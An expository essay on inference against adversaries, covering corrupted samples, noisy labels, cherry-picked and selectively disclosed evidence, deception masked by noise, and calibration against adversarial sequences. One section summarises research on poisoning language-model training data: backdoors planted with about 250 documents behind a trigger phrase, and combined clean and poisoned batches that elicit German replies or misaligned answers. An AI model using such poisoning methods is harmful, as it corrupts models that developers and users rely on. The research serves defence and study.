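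The usual test of whether the true mean is zero adds up the readings and checks whether the total is longer than chance would make it. If the mean is zero, the total points in a random direction, and in a million dimensions nobody can guess that direction in advance. But an opponent who sees the readings can add a false one that points the same way, making the total longer. Canonne and colleagues note that one corrupted reading can be enough to fool this test, even after the agent has removed the obvious outliers.

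This does not contradict Blanc and Valiant's theorem that adaptive and oblivious opponents are equivalent, because under the theorem the agent may collect a larger sample. In mean testing, an adaptive opponent raises the number of readings the agent needs from n to about n^(4/3) at suitable settings, far below the n⁴ allowed by the theorem. For n = 1,000, that is about ten thousand readings instead of a trillion. The theorem's bound also contains a factor that can grow with the logarithm of the number of values a reading can take, so it does not cover the unlearnable problem in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*.

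Canonne and colleagues suggest that keeping training data secret could be a partial defence, while Blanc and Valiant conclude that private data is not much more robust than public data. They disagree mostly about whether a polynomial factor in the number of readings is large. Secrecy adds little for an agent that can easily collect more data, but needing five times as many readings matters a great deal if each reading is a patient in a trial. Secrecy may not reduce the number of readings in practice, because Canonne and colleagues also give evidence that any fast test needs the larger number against an oblivious opponent too.

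Blanc and colleagues proved that an adaptive opponent, who sees the data, has essentially no advantage over one who does not when the algorithm uses the data only to estimate averages. This class of algorithms included every method then known to withstand adversarial noise. They also discuss a popular technique for picking out the relevant variables in a data set, which often fails against an adaptive opponent but succeeds against one who does not see the data. Running the technique on a random subset of a larger sample makes it work against both.

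### Learning from labelled examples

An agent that learns a rule from labelled examples, such as which messages are spam, faces the same contrast. Suppose each label is wrong at random with probability η. A rule that is wrong in a share e of cases will disagree with a share η + (1 − 2η)e of the labels. At 40% noise, a perfect rule disagrees with 40% of the labels and a rule that errs 10% of the time disagrees with 42%, so the better rule still has fewer disagreements. Angluin and Laird proved in *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988) that choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements works at any noise rate below 1/2. Their bound on the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², so going from 30% to 40% wrong labels quadruples it.

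Under malicious noise, an opponent supplies both the inputs and the labels for a share of the examples. Kearns and Li's limit on that share, about 9% for a target error of 10%, comes from a simple attack. Suppose one message makes up 10% of honest traffic, and an opponent who controls 1/11 of the examples sends only that message, always with the wrong label. Honest copies make up 10% of the other 10/11, which is also 1/11, so the right and wrong labels are equally common. A learner that must choose one label for the message can then be wrong on 10% of honest traffic.

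An opponent who can choose which labels to flip does even more damage. If one message makes up 20% of traffic, flipping half its labels changes 10% of all labels and can cause an error of 20%. Similarly, an opponent who could choose which genuine readings to replace nearly doubled the shift in the median.

### Bayesian agents and outliers

A Bayesian agent that models its readings as normal is as vulnerable to a corrupted reading as the mean is. With 100 readings and a nearly flat prior, its posterior is centred on their average and has a standard deviation of 0.1. If one reading increases by 1,000, the centre moves by 10, or 100 posterior standard deviations, yet the agent stays just as confident. In this model, the likelihood ratio between two possible means has no upper limit, so a single reading can outweigh any amount of other evidence.

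A common remedy is to use a likelihood with heavier tails, which makes extreme readings less surprising. With a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, a reading at distance u from the estimate pulls on it with strength 5u/(4 + u²). The pull peaks at u = 2 and then fades, so the agent largely ignores extreme values. In the running example, if 10% of the readings are outliers at +20, they shift the estimate by only about 0.04, compared with 2 for the mean. An opponent who knows this will choose plausible values. Outliers near +2 shift the estimate by about 0.18, nearly as much as the mean's shift of 0.2.

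More data then makes the agent confidently wrong. After 10,000 readings, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.012, and the true mean lies 15 standard deviations from its centre. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2019) proposes that the agent condition on the ideal, uncorrupted data having been close to the observed data, rather than on having seen exactly the observed data. A convenient approximation to this coarsened posterior raises the likelihood to the power 1/(1 + *n*/*a*), where *n* is the number of readings and *a* is a constant that the agent chooses, so the data never count for more than *a* readings. With *a* = 100 and the t likelihood, the posterior's standard deviation stays near 0.12, and the true mean lies about 1.5 standard deviations from the centre.

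The drawback is that the agent never becomes more certain than 100 readings would allow, even if all its data are clean. The power by itself also doesn't move the centre of the estimate, so an agent that combines it with a normal likelihood will still put the mean near 2 when the outliers are at +20. Coarsening was developed for models that are slightly wrong, and an agent facing an opponent also needs a likelihood with bounded influence.

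Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, proved that two models can be extremely close by standard measures and yet lead to nearly opposite conclusions from the same data, if the data are precise enough. For example, suppose an agent is almost certain that a reading comes from a standard normal distribution, but gives a one-in-a-million chance to a second hypothesis, which predicts one particular value near zero to ten decimal places. If that value turns up, it is about 25 billion times as likely under the second hypothesis, so the odds become about 25,000 to 1 in favour of that hypothesis.

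In the theorem, someone must choose the altered model to fit the data, which limits what the theorem implies about ordinary scientific work. The danger is more realistic when an opponent knows the agent's model and can send the one value that triggers such a hypothesis. Rounding helps a lot. If the agent records readings to one decimal place, the likelihood ratio in the example falls to about 25, and the probability of the odd hypothesis stays negligible.

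### Poisoned training data for language models

An opponent can influence a language model through its training data as well as through the documents and memories it consults later. Because much of the training data comes from the public web, the opponent's share is usually tiny, and researchers used to assume that an attack's success depended on that share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger is called a backdoor.

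The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' data and only 0.00016% of the largest models'. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

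This seems to conflict with the results on averages, where such a small share would do almost nothing. The likely explanation is that the backdoor concerns only what follows the trigger, which clean documents don't contain. The opponent therefore supplies all the evidence about what follows the trigger, which is beyond any breakdown threshold. The model's average behaviour barely changes, as the theory would predict.

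The share of training text that is poisoned does seem to matter when the target is an ordinary question that clean text also addresses. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often models preferred an entity promoted in planted public comments. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference rose by 3 percentage points when the comments made up 0.001% of the training text, and by 19 points at 0.1%. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, then removed much of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic training of this kind, though they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them.

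Adding clean data can also increase the effect of poisoned data, which cannot happen with an average. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but another copy of the model had written them while under instructions to answer in German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt contained a name that had appeared only with the poisoned lists, and never otherwise.

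They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the name always occurs together with the task of continuing a list, so the learner cannot separate their effects and attributes the German to the task. The clean data show the same task without German, which rules out this harmless explanation and leaves the name. The regression model does not explain why enough poisoned data sometimes works without any clean data.

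The effect also occurred with more worrying behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with a prompt asking for it. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the training set, the figure rose to 15.7%, but under a normal prompt it stayed near the original level. The experiments used small models and purpose-built data, and clean data on unrelated tasks had a weaker effect or none. They still show that a developer who tests each batch of training data separately can approve two batches that create a backdoor when combined.

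## Coin tosses reported by an interested or unknown source

An opponent can mislead an agent by choosing which true observations it sees, without adding or altering any. *Deception by cherry picking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. A coin lands heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, and the agent starts at even odds between the two. Someone else tosses it 2,000 times and reports 100 of the tosses, 70 of them heads.

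If the 100 tosses are a random sample, each head doubles the odds on the 2/3 coin and each tail halves them. The likelihood ratio is therefore

2^70 ÷ 2^30 = 2^40,

or about 1.1 trillion.

Now suppose the reporter wants the agent to believe in the 2/3 coin and picks the 100 tosses to suit. In 2,000 tosses, the 1/3 coin gives about 667 heads, with a standard deviation of 21, so there are practically always 70 heads to show. The same is true of the 2/3 coin, which also gives plenty of tails. The agent has learned only that such a sample was available, and the likelihood ratio is

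P(sample available with the 2/3 coin) ÷ P(sample available with the 1/3 coin) ≈ 1 ÷ 1 = 1.

The agent should stay at even odds. Even a slight suspicion of the reporter makes the report much weaker evidence. A random sample of 100 tosses from the 2/3 coin contains exactly 70 heads 6.7% of the time. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the reporter would show 70 heads whichever coin was tossed, the likelihood ratio falls from a trillion to (0.99 × 0.067 + 0.01) ÷ 0.01, or about 8.

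The essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* applies the lesson of the Monty Hall puzzle to the same coin. The reporter tosses it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. The right probability for the 2/3 coin depends on the reporter's rule:

- 89%, if the reporter had decided in advance to report those three tosses;
- 59%, if the reporter names three heads at random whenever there are at least three;
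- 6%, if the reporter names every head.

### Why outlier rejection does not help

The median and the filtering algorithm protect an average by discarding readings that don't look genuine or limiting their influence. They would not help here, because every reading is genuine and a sample with 70 heads is typical of the 2/3 coin. The distortion comes entirely from leaving out the other 1,900 tosses.

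The agent can still protect itself if it knows how many tosses there were and the reporter can hide only some of them. If the reporter can hide a third of 2,000 tosses, either coin can yield a report of 667 heads and 667 tails, and the agent learns nothing. If the reporter can hide only a smaller share, a long record from the 1/3 coin always shows more tails and one from the 2/3 coin always shows more heads, so the agent can identify the coin from the majority. The breakdown threshold is therefore one third for hiding tosses. It is one sixth for rewriting them, because turning 333 tails into heads makes the 1/3 coin look fair. A reporter must hide twice as many tosses as it would have to rewrite, but one who shows only 100 of the 2,000 has hidden 95% of them, far more than the threshold.

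Restricting which samples the reporter may choose also helps. Suppose the 100 tosses have to be consecutive. There are 1,901 such runs, and with the 1/3 coin the chance that any of them contains 70 or more heads is at most about 1 in 7 billion. With the 2/3 coin it is close to certain, so a run like that is strong evidence for the 2/3 coin even if the reporter searched for it.

*Deception by cherry picking* suggests, without proving it, a general rule of subtracting the number of bits needed to describe the selection from the bits of evidence. The 70 heads provide 40 bits of evidence. Describing one run out of 1,901 takes about 11 bits, which leaves 29, but describing an arbitrary choice of 100 tosses out of 2,000 takes about 568, far more than the heads provide. The rule also assumes that the reporter would behave the same way with either coin. If the reporter speaks only when the coin is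 the 1/3 one, any report shows that it is the 1/3 coin, however many heads it contains.

### Inferring the worst from silence

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. The buyer may well wonder whether the salesman has other charts that he chose not to show. Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman showed independently in 1981 that a sufficiently sceptical buyer can force a seller to disclose such withheld information.

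Suppose a seller knows a product's quality, a number spread evenly from 0 to 100, and can either prove it or say nothing. If buyers took silence to mean average quality, every seller above 50 would do better to prove it. Buyers would then infer that silent sellers have a quality between 0 and 50, with an average of 25, so every seller above 25 would prove it too. This argument, which economists call unravelling, repeats until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from proving quality. Buyers who assume the worst about whatever a seller withholds therefore learn the quality of every product.

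The same policy works on the coin. If the agent counts every withheld toss as a tail, a reporter who wants to suggest the 2/3 coin will show every head. The agent then sees about 1,333 heads from the 2/3 coin or about 667 from the other, so it can tell the coins apart without trusting the reporter.

This works only if the reporter cannot lie. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, contrast these disclosure games with "cheap talk", in which the reporter faces no extra penalty for lying. They study the case in between, where a detector catches some lies, and find that a detector that catches more lies encourages honesty more than one that raises fewer false alarms. The agent must also know which result the reporter favors, since otherwise it can't tell whether the worst case for a hidden toss is a head or a tail.

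The agent must also know that the reporter is informed. In a model by Ronald Dye, the seller may have no evidence to show, so a silent seller isn't necessarily hiding low quality. If 90% of sellers in the example above can prove their quality, the unravelling stops at 24. Sellers below that level stay silent, and buyers treat silent sellers as if their quality were 24. If only half can prove their quality, the unravelling stops at 41.

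Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, extends this to reporters with large data sets whose size the agent doesn't know. Such a reporter does best to drop observations until the rest look like the complete data of someone with a better case. For instance, a reporter with 2,000 tosses of the 1/3 coin can delete 1,000 tails and show 667 heads and 333 tails, just as an honest reporter with 1,000 tosses of the 2/3 coin would. If both kinds of reporter are equally common, the agent can do no better than even odds on which coin was tossed. The agent's doubt hurts the honest reporter, while the one with the worse coin gains. Gao finds that the deception disappears as the agent becomes certain how much data the reporter has.

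Finally, scepticism works only if the reporter can show every toss. If there is room for only 100 of the 2,000 tosses, even an honest reporter has to withhold the other 1,900. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, for a version of Milgrom's model, that when a reporter can show only a fixed number of observations, the amount the agent learns falls to zero as the number the reporter holds grows.

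They also tested this on 414 students. A sender saw the colour of an urn and a number of balls from it, and could show some of the balls to a receiver. The sender earned more the more strongly the receiver believed that the urn was red. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. When the sender had only one ball and it was an A, the urn was red with probability 82%, and receivers guessed 82% on average. When the sender picked the best of 50 balls, an A was almost always available from either urn, so receivers should in theory have guessed 50%, but they guessed 64%.

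The receivers were partly justified in this, because a minority of senders avoided showing good balls from the yellow urn, even though it cost them money. Given how senders actually behaved, the regression estimates put the best guess at about 55%. So receivers understood that the sender had selected the ball but adjusted too little for this. Requiring senders to disclose a set number of balls would not have helped, since those with 50 to choose from already showed as many as they could.

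Some selection can be informative. When senders could show three balls, the predicted correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess was 0.69 if they had 3 balls to choose from and 0.84 if they had 10. The correlation rose because a sender who can't find three good balls among ten probably has a yellow urn. With 50 balls to choose from, the correlation fell to 0.22.

Another possible remedy is to add a second reporter with the opposite interest, and *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* notes that courts rely on this. The remedy works if each side can show everything that helps its case. If each may show only 100 tosses, one will show 100 heads and the other 100 tails, and the agent will learn nothing about the coin's bias.

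### Half-truths and an agent that suspects nothing

All these defences require the agent to know that someone is selecting its evidence. In *Deception through Half-Truths*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) studied an agent that doesn't know this. The agent observes some variables, uses Bayes' rule to predict others that depend on them, and assumes any missing observations are accidental. An attacker who sees all the variables can hide a limited number but cannot change any. Estornell and colleagues proved that the agent's resulting belief can be as wrong as possible.

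Their construction resembles a building with 1,000 smoke detectors, each of which independently goes off with probability 0.7%. The building is on fire if any detector has gone off. Typically about seven have, and the attacker hides their readings. The agent sees 993 quiet detectors and seven missing readings. It calculates a probability of 0.993^7, or about 95%, that the other seven detectors are also quiet, and concludes that there is probably no fire. With more detectors, its confidence in the wrong answer approaches 100%.

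The attacker has hidden less than 1% of the readings, and every reading the agent receives is correct. The agent's mistake is in the likelihood it assigns to the gaps. An agent that allowed for an attacker would compare the probability that exactly these seven readings are missing if there is a fire with the probability if there isn't.

Estornell and colleagues also show that finding the best readings to hide is computationally hard in general. Unless P = NP, no fast method is guaranteed to come within even a polynomial factor of the best result. This gives a defender little protection, because it concerns the hardest cases. In the smoke detector example, the attacker only has to hide the detectors that went off. When each variable's effect on the prediction is linear, a fast algorithm finds the best choice exactly.

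Language models can also draw false conclusions from selected truths. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged true fragments of news into series of posts, and most of the models they tested accepted rumours that no single fragment established. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* that even one true, properly sourced sentence can overturn a correct answer.

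### A source of unknown quality

An agent may doubt a report even without a reason to suspect the reporter. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) describes a Bayesian agent that gives some probability to the source being as described and the rest to another process that might have produced the same message. Such an agent gives less weight to rare messages. Suppose a relative asks for money with probability 2/3 when in need and 1/3 otherwise, while an acquaintance asks with probability 0.02% when in need and 0.01% otherwise. If the agent trusts the messages completely, a request from either person doubles the odds that they are in need. But if 1% of all messages come from scammers who always ask for money, the relative's request multiplies the odds by 1.97 and the acquaintance's by only 1.01.

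That calculation needs a figure for the share of scammers. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) ask what an agent should believe when it can't put a probability on the quality of its source. The world is in one of two states, equally likely at the start, and the agent receives *n* reports. Each report points to the true state with probability π, the precision of the source. The agent knows only that π is the same for every report and lies between 1/2 (useless) and 1 (perfect).

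Before seeing any reports, the agent commits to a rule that says what probability it will hold after each possible count. Its regret is the expected squared difference between that probability and the posterior of an oracle who knows π. An opponent called Nature chooses π, possibly at random, to make the regret as large as possible. The agent looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. (If it minimised its worst-case error instead, Nature would always choose a useless source, and the agent would do best to ignore all evidence.)

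Suppose there is a single report, which the oracle believes with probability π. If the agent believes it with probability *a*, its regret is (π − *a*)², which is largest at one of the extremes, π = 1/2 or π = 1. The agent minimizes its maximum regret by choosing *a* = 3/4, which gives a regret of 1/16 at both extremes. Nature's best strategy is to pick a useless source or a perfect one with equal probability, and 3/4 is also the Bayesian posterior for that mixture. The minimax rule is therefore a Bayesian rule with a particular prior, as in the Grünwald and Halpern problems.

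With many reports, Nature can't use a perfect source any more, because unanimous reports would quickly give it away. It mixes a useless source, with probability 0.52, and a slightly informative one, with precision

π = 1/2 + 0.8/√*n*.

For 2,000 reports this is about 51.8%, and for 10,000 it is 50.8%. The square root is there because chance variation grows as √*n*. A useless source gives an average of *n*/2 reports for each state, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. Nature's informative source shifts the expected count by 0.8√*n*, which is 1.6 standard deviations for any *n*. If the precision fell more slowly, the agent could eventually identify the source and learn the state. If it fell faster, even the oracle would learn nothing, and the agent would have nothing to regret.

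More data therefore never brings the worst-case regret down to zero. By the paper's formulas, it levels off at about 0.033, roughly half its value for a single report. A regret of 0.033 corresponds to a typical gap of 18 percentage points between the agent's belief and the oracle's. Che and colleagues prove that the square-root scaling also holds, and that regret also never vanishes, for other standard measures of error and for reports with more than two possible values.

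The worst source in this result gets weaker as the agent collects more data. If the source instead has a fixed precision above 1/2, the agent does learn the state, but its robustness makes it learn more slowly than the oracle. The agent's expected squared error falls as exp(−*C*√*n*), where *C* is larger for a more precise source, while the oracle's error falls at least as fast as exp(−*cn*) for some constant *c*. To go from an error of one in a million to one in a trillion, the oracle needs at most about twice as many reports and the robust agent about four times as many.

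Robustness also makes the agent less confident in the coin example. Each toss points to the right coin with probability 2/3, so an agent that knows this and sees a random sample with 70 heads puts the odds at a trillion to 1. The robust agent's large-sample rule gives about 150 to 1. These odds are much lower, but they still amount to a probability of 99.3%, which is as good as certainty for many decisions. In small samples, the rule can instead make the agent overconfident. After one report from a source with precision 60%, the robust agent believes the report with probability 75%, while the oracle believes it with probability 60%.

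However, the result assumes that the source is never systematically misleading. A precision of at least 1/2 means that a report of heads always favours the 2/3 coin, if only slightly. If the precision could be anywhere between 0 and 1, Nature could mix a source that is always right with one that is always wrong, and the agent's best rule would be to stay at 50% whatever it saw. The model also excludes the cherry-picking reporter, who shows 70 heads with either coin. The robust agent would still end up 99.3% sure of the 2/3 coin after seeing that report. Nor does the model allow an opponent who controls the sequence toss by toss. "Nature" is a much milder opponent than the word "adversarial" in the paper suggests, and the rule is better suited to an agent worried about a weak source than to one worried about a dishonest source.

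### Deception concealed in noise

An opponent can stay unnoticed by acting only when chance would produce the same observation anyway. *Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (Noor and Payró, 2026) models this as a predator approaching its prey in a forest. In each period the forest makes a sound with a known probability, independently of earlier periods. If there is a predator, it can step during a natural sound, which hides the step, or step during a silence and make a sound itself. The prey hears only whether there was a sound, and decides whether to stay vigilant, which lowers its payoff. The predator is perfectly patient, and each step improves its chances in an eventual attack.

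If the prey thinks danger is so unlikely that it relaxes, the predator can choose to move only when natural sounds mask its own. The sequence of sounds then has the same probability with a predator as without one, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and no statistical test can reveal the predator. Noor and Payró compare this to a company that buys a rival's shares within the normal flow of trading.

A suspicious prey is harder to deceive, because it stays suspicious if the predator doesn't change how often it hears sounds. In the equilibrium that calms the prey fastest, the predator makes extra noise. The prey knows this and expects a dangerous forest to be loud, so a single silence is strong evidence of safety. Suppose natural sounds occur half the time, and the prey starts at a 50% probability of danger and relaxes at 20%. The predator then steps in 75% of the moments that would otherwise be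 silent, which raises the probability of a sound in a dangerous forest to 87.5%. Silence is now four times as likely in a safe forest as in a dangerous one, so hearing it lowers the prey's probability of danger to exactly 20%. After that, the predator moves only during natural sounds, so the prey gets no further evidence of it.

If there is a sound instead, the prey's suspicion rises to 64%. The next silence must then be more reassuring to bring suspicion down to 20%, so the predator must make silence rarer still. The probability of another sound rises to 93%, then to 96%, and approaches 100% as the streak continues. In a safe forest, that probability stays at 50%. Streaks that become more likely to continue the longer they last are therefore characteristic of this kind of deception.

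If the predator added sounds at a constant rate to avoid leaving a pattern, the forest would be louder than normal on average, and a prey that listened for long enough would notice. In the equilibria that Noor and Payró study, the predator either imitates nature perfectly or produces sounds that depend on what came before.

The streaks help the prey only to a limited extent. It already takes them into account and still relaxes after the first silence, because that is the right decision given the evidence so far. The test also depends on knowing that natural sounds are independent and how often they occur. In many real settings, such as share trading, ordinary activity also comes in bursts, so a streak would be much weaker evidence of an opponent.

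## Forecasting a sequence that an opponent controls

An agent that makes a long series of forecasts or bets gives an opponent a new advantage. If the agent follows a fixed rule, the opponent can predict the next one and choose the outcome that proves it wrong.

Suppose an opponent offers an agent a series of bets on a coin. In each round the agent calls heads or tails, winning $2 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong. The opponent can make the coin land either way and can predict each call. The agent assumes that the coin has some fixed probability of landing heads, starts by treating every value as equally likely, and updates by Bayes' rule. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, it therefore puts the probability of heads at (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). It calls the likelier side, or heads if there is a tie.

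| Round | Agent's probability of heads | Call | Gain the agent expects | Toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | heads | $0.50 | tails |
| 2 | 1/3 | tails | $1.00 | heads |
| 3 | 1/2 | heads | $0.50 | tails |
| 4 | 2/5 | tails | $0.80 | heads |

The coin keeps alternating, and after 1,000 rounds the agent has lost $1,000. Its posterior is centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so it is nearly certain that the coin is fair. It still expects to gain about $0.50 on the next bet, so it never sees a reason to quit.

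The agent is right that half the tosses land heads, but it wrongly assumed that each toss is independent of its call. If it had assigned even a one-in-a-thousand probability to the hypothesis that the coin always lands opposite to its call, 20 rounds would have raised the odds on that hypothesis to nearly 4,000 to 1. But an opponent who knew the agent was considering this hypothesis could let it win occasionally and still profit, as long as the agent won fewer than a third of the bets. A simpler defence is for the agent to choose its calls by privately tossing its own coin. It is then right half the time whatever the opponent does, and gains $0.50 per round on average.

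### Why a predictable forecaster fails

Statisticians often judge a series of forecasts by its calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, on about 70% of the days with a forecast of 70%, and so on. To measure the error, take each forecast value *p*, count the *n* days with that forecast and the *m* of them on which it rained, and add up

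|*m* − *pn*|

over all the values. If it rained on 60 of the 100 days with a forecast of 70%, those days add 10 to the total. Dividing the total by the number of days *T* gives the average error.

No deterministic forecaster can guarantee a small error. V'yugin (2008), in *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences*, writes out a strategy due to Oakes that defeats all of them. The opponent makes it rain if the forecast is below 1/2 and keeps it dry otherwise. The proof takes two lines:

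- If *p* is at least 1/2, it never rains on those days, so *m* = 0 and the error is *pn*, which is at least *n*/2.
- If *p* is below 1/2, it always rains, so *m* = *n* and the error is (1 − *p*)*n*, which is more than *n*/2.

The total error is therefore at least *T*/2, an average of at least 50 percentage points per round, however long the forecaster learns. This happened in the coin game. The Bayesian agent's forecast was exactly 50% in every odd round, when the coin landed tails, and slightly lower in every even round, when it landed heads.

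### A forecaster that keeps its draw secret

The proof holds only if the opponent can work out the forecast before choosing the weather. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can guarantee calibration whatever the weather does. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that journals repeatedly rejected their paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and that it was published only in 1998, seven years after the technical report.

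Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple method. Suppose the forecasts are multiples of 10%. For each value, the forecaster tracks the gap between how many days with that forecast were rainy and how many should have been. If a value has no gap, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise, there are two neighbouring values with too much rain at the lower one and too little at the higher one. The forecaster picks between them at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps.

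For example, suppose it has rained on 6 more days than predicted when the forecast was 60%, and on 3 fewer than predicted when it was 70%. The forecaster now says 60% with probability 1/3 and 70% with probability 2/3. Rain would widen the gap at 60% but narrow the gap at 70%, and a dry day would do the opposite. Whether or not it rains, the sum of the two squared gaps, now 45, rises by less than 1 on average. An opponent who could see the chosen forecast before setting the weather would make it rain after 60% and keep it dry after 70%, raising the sum by nearly 5 in either case.

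The opponent may know the method, all past forecasts, the two candidates and their probabilities. Only the current draw has to stay secret until the opponent has fixed the outcome.

Hart's proof shows why such a method must exist. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, it could announce the true probability of rain each day, rounded to one of *N* values. By the minimax theorem, a single randomised strategy therefore does as well against every opponent. Rounding adds about *T*/*N* to the total error over *T* days. Each value is used on about *T*/*N* days, so chance adds about √(*T*/*N*) per value, or √(*NT*) in all. The two sources of error balance when *N* is about *T*^(1/3), which gives a total error of order *T*^(2/3). For a million days, that is about 10,000, or an average error of about 1%.

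This bound stood for more than two decades. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) lowered the exponent with a better way to cancel old errors. If it has rained too often on days with a forecast of 60%, the forecaster can offset the error by forecasting 60% again on a day when rain is less likely than that. The proof did not give a number for the new exponent or a practical algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) supplied an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) obtained the first explicit exponent, 0.662942288. Leaving out constants, this lowers the bound on total error over a million days from 10,000 to about 9,500.

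The error may fall much further, but not to the level of random error. If it rains at random with a known probability, a forecaster who always announces that probability has a total error of order √*T* over *T* days, or about 1,000 for a million days. Dagan and colleagues proved that an opponent can force an error of order *T*^0.54389, or about 1,800, even if the opponent is oblivious, meaning that it never sees the forecasts.

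### Forecasts that need no secret

A forecaster does not need randomness if it can announce a narrow interval instead of a single number. In Gupta and Ramdas's *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022), the forecaster announces an interval such as 60–70%, and the day counts towards whichever end is closer to the outcome. In the example above, a rainy day then counts towards 70%, where there has been too little rain, and a dry day counts towards 60%, where there has been too much. Either outcome improves the record, so the forecaster does not need to hide its forecast from the opponent. With ten possible values, the average error exceeds a fixed tolerance of 5% by at most 10/*T*. With randomised single-number forecasts, the excess can shrink no faster than 1/√*T*. For most people, a forecast of 60–70% is nearly as useful as one of 65%.

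*An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a deterministic forecaster that gives single numbers. It finds the same kind of interval and announces either end. Over *T* days, its forecasts differ from some perfectly calibrated sequence by a total of at most 2√*T* + 1, which for a million days is an average of about 0.2 percentage points per forecast. This is consistent with Oakes's result because the usual calibration error treats 49.9% and 50% as unrelated forecasts. If rain always follows a forecast of 49.9% and never follows one of 50%, both forecasts have large errors, even though forecasting 50% every day would have had no error if it rained on half of them.

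Smooth calibration error, which treats nearby forecasts as nearly the same, can grow much faster against an opponent than against chance. Ji and Gu (2026) report in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that a forecaster facing a fair coin for *T* rounds can keep this error down to a power of log *T* by adjusting its forecasts slightly to make up for earlier errors. They proved that an opponent can force an error of order √*T*, even if it fixes the sequence in advance, which matches what the best forecasters achieve.

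The adaptive version of their opponent penalizes shading. If it has rained more than the forecasts implied, the opponent raises the chance of rain, so the forecaster has to announce an even higher figure to catch up. If it has rained less, the opponent lowers the chance, and the forecaster has to go lower still. High forecasts are then consistently too high and low ones too low, which the smooth measure detects. If the forecaster doesn't shade enough and the total discrepancy reaches √*T*/3, the opponent makes the weather constant from then on, so the discrepancy can never shrink.

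Smooth calibration does not protect an agent whose action changes abruptly at one value. In the coin game, the Bayesian agent loses every bet because it switches sides at exactly 50%. Yet over 1,000 rounds its forecasts differ from a constant 50% by a total of only about 1.5, and a constant 50% is perfectly calibrated for an alternating coin. Foster and Hart point out that smooth calibration is enough when people can randomise or change their action gradually near the point of indifference, as they often can.

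### The objection that calibration is uninformative

A forecaster can guarantee calibration without knowing anything about the weather, so calibration is weak evidence of expertise. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

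The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. It is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The refinement score measures how much the weather varies among days with the same forecast, so it reflects the forecaster's expertise. A forecaster who says 75% and 25% on alternate days has sorted the rainy days from the dry ones perfectly but given them the wrong probabilities. Foster and Hart prove that an agent can correct such errors as it goes, even against an opponent, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast.

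One could also require calibration on odd and even days separately, a test that the constant 50% forecast would fail. Randomised forecasters can pass any fixed list of such tests, but not every test a computer could run. V'yugin proved that a random process can, with probability close to 1, generate a sequence on which each computable forecaster in a broad class fails at least one of these computable tests.

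Calibration is still valuable to people who act on forecasts. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) compares a user who trusts the forecasts with one who knows the overall frequency of rain in advance and acts on it every day. The second user knows only that frequency, unlike an oracle who knows how good a source is. The first user's regret is the second user's total payoff minus their own. For any user whose daily payoff lies between −1 and 1, regret is at most four times the total calibration error.

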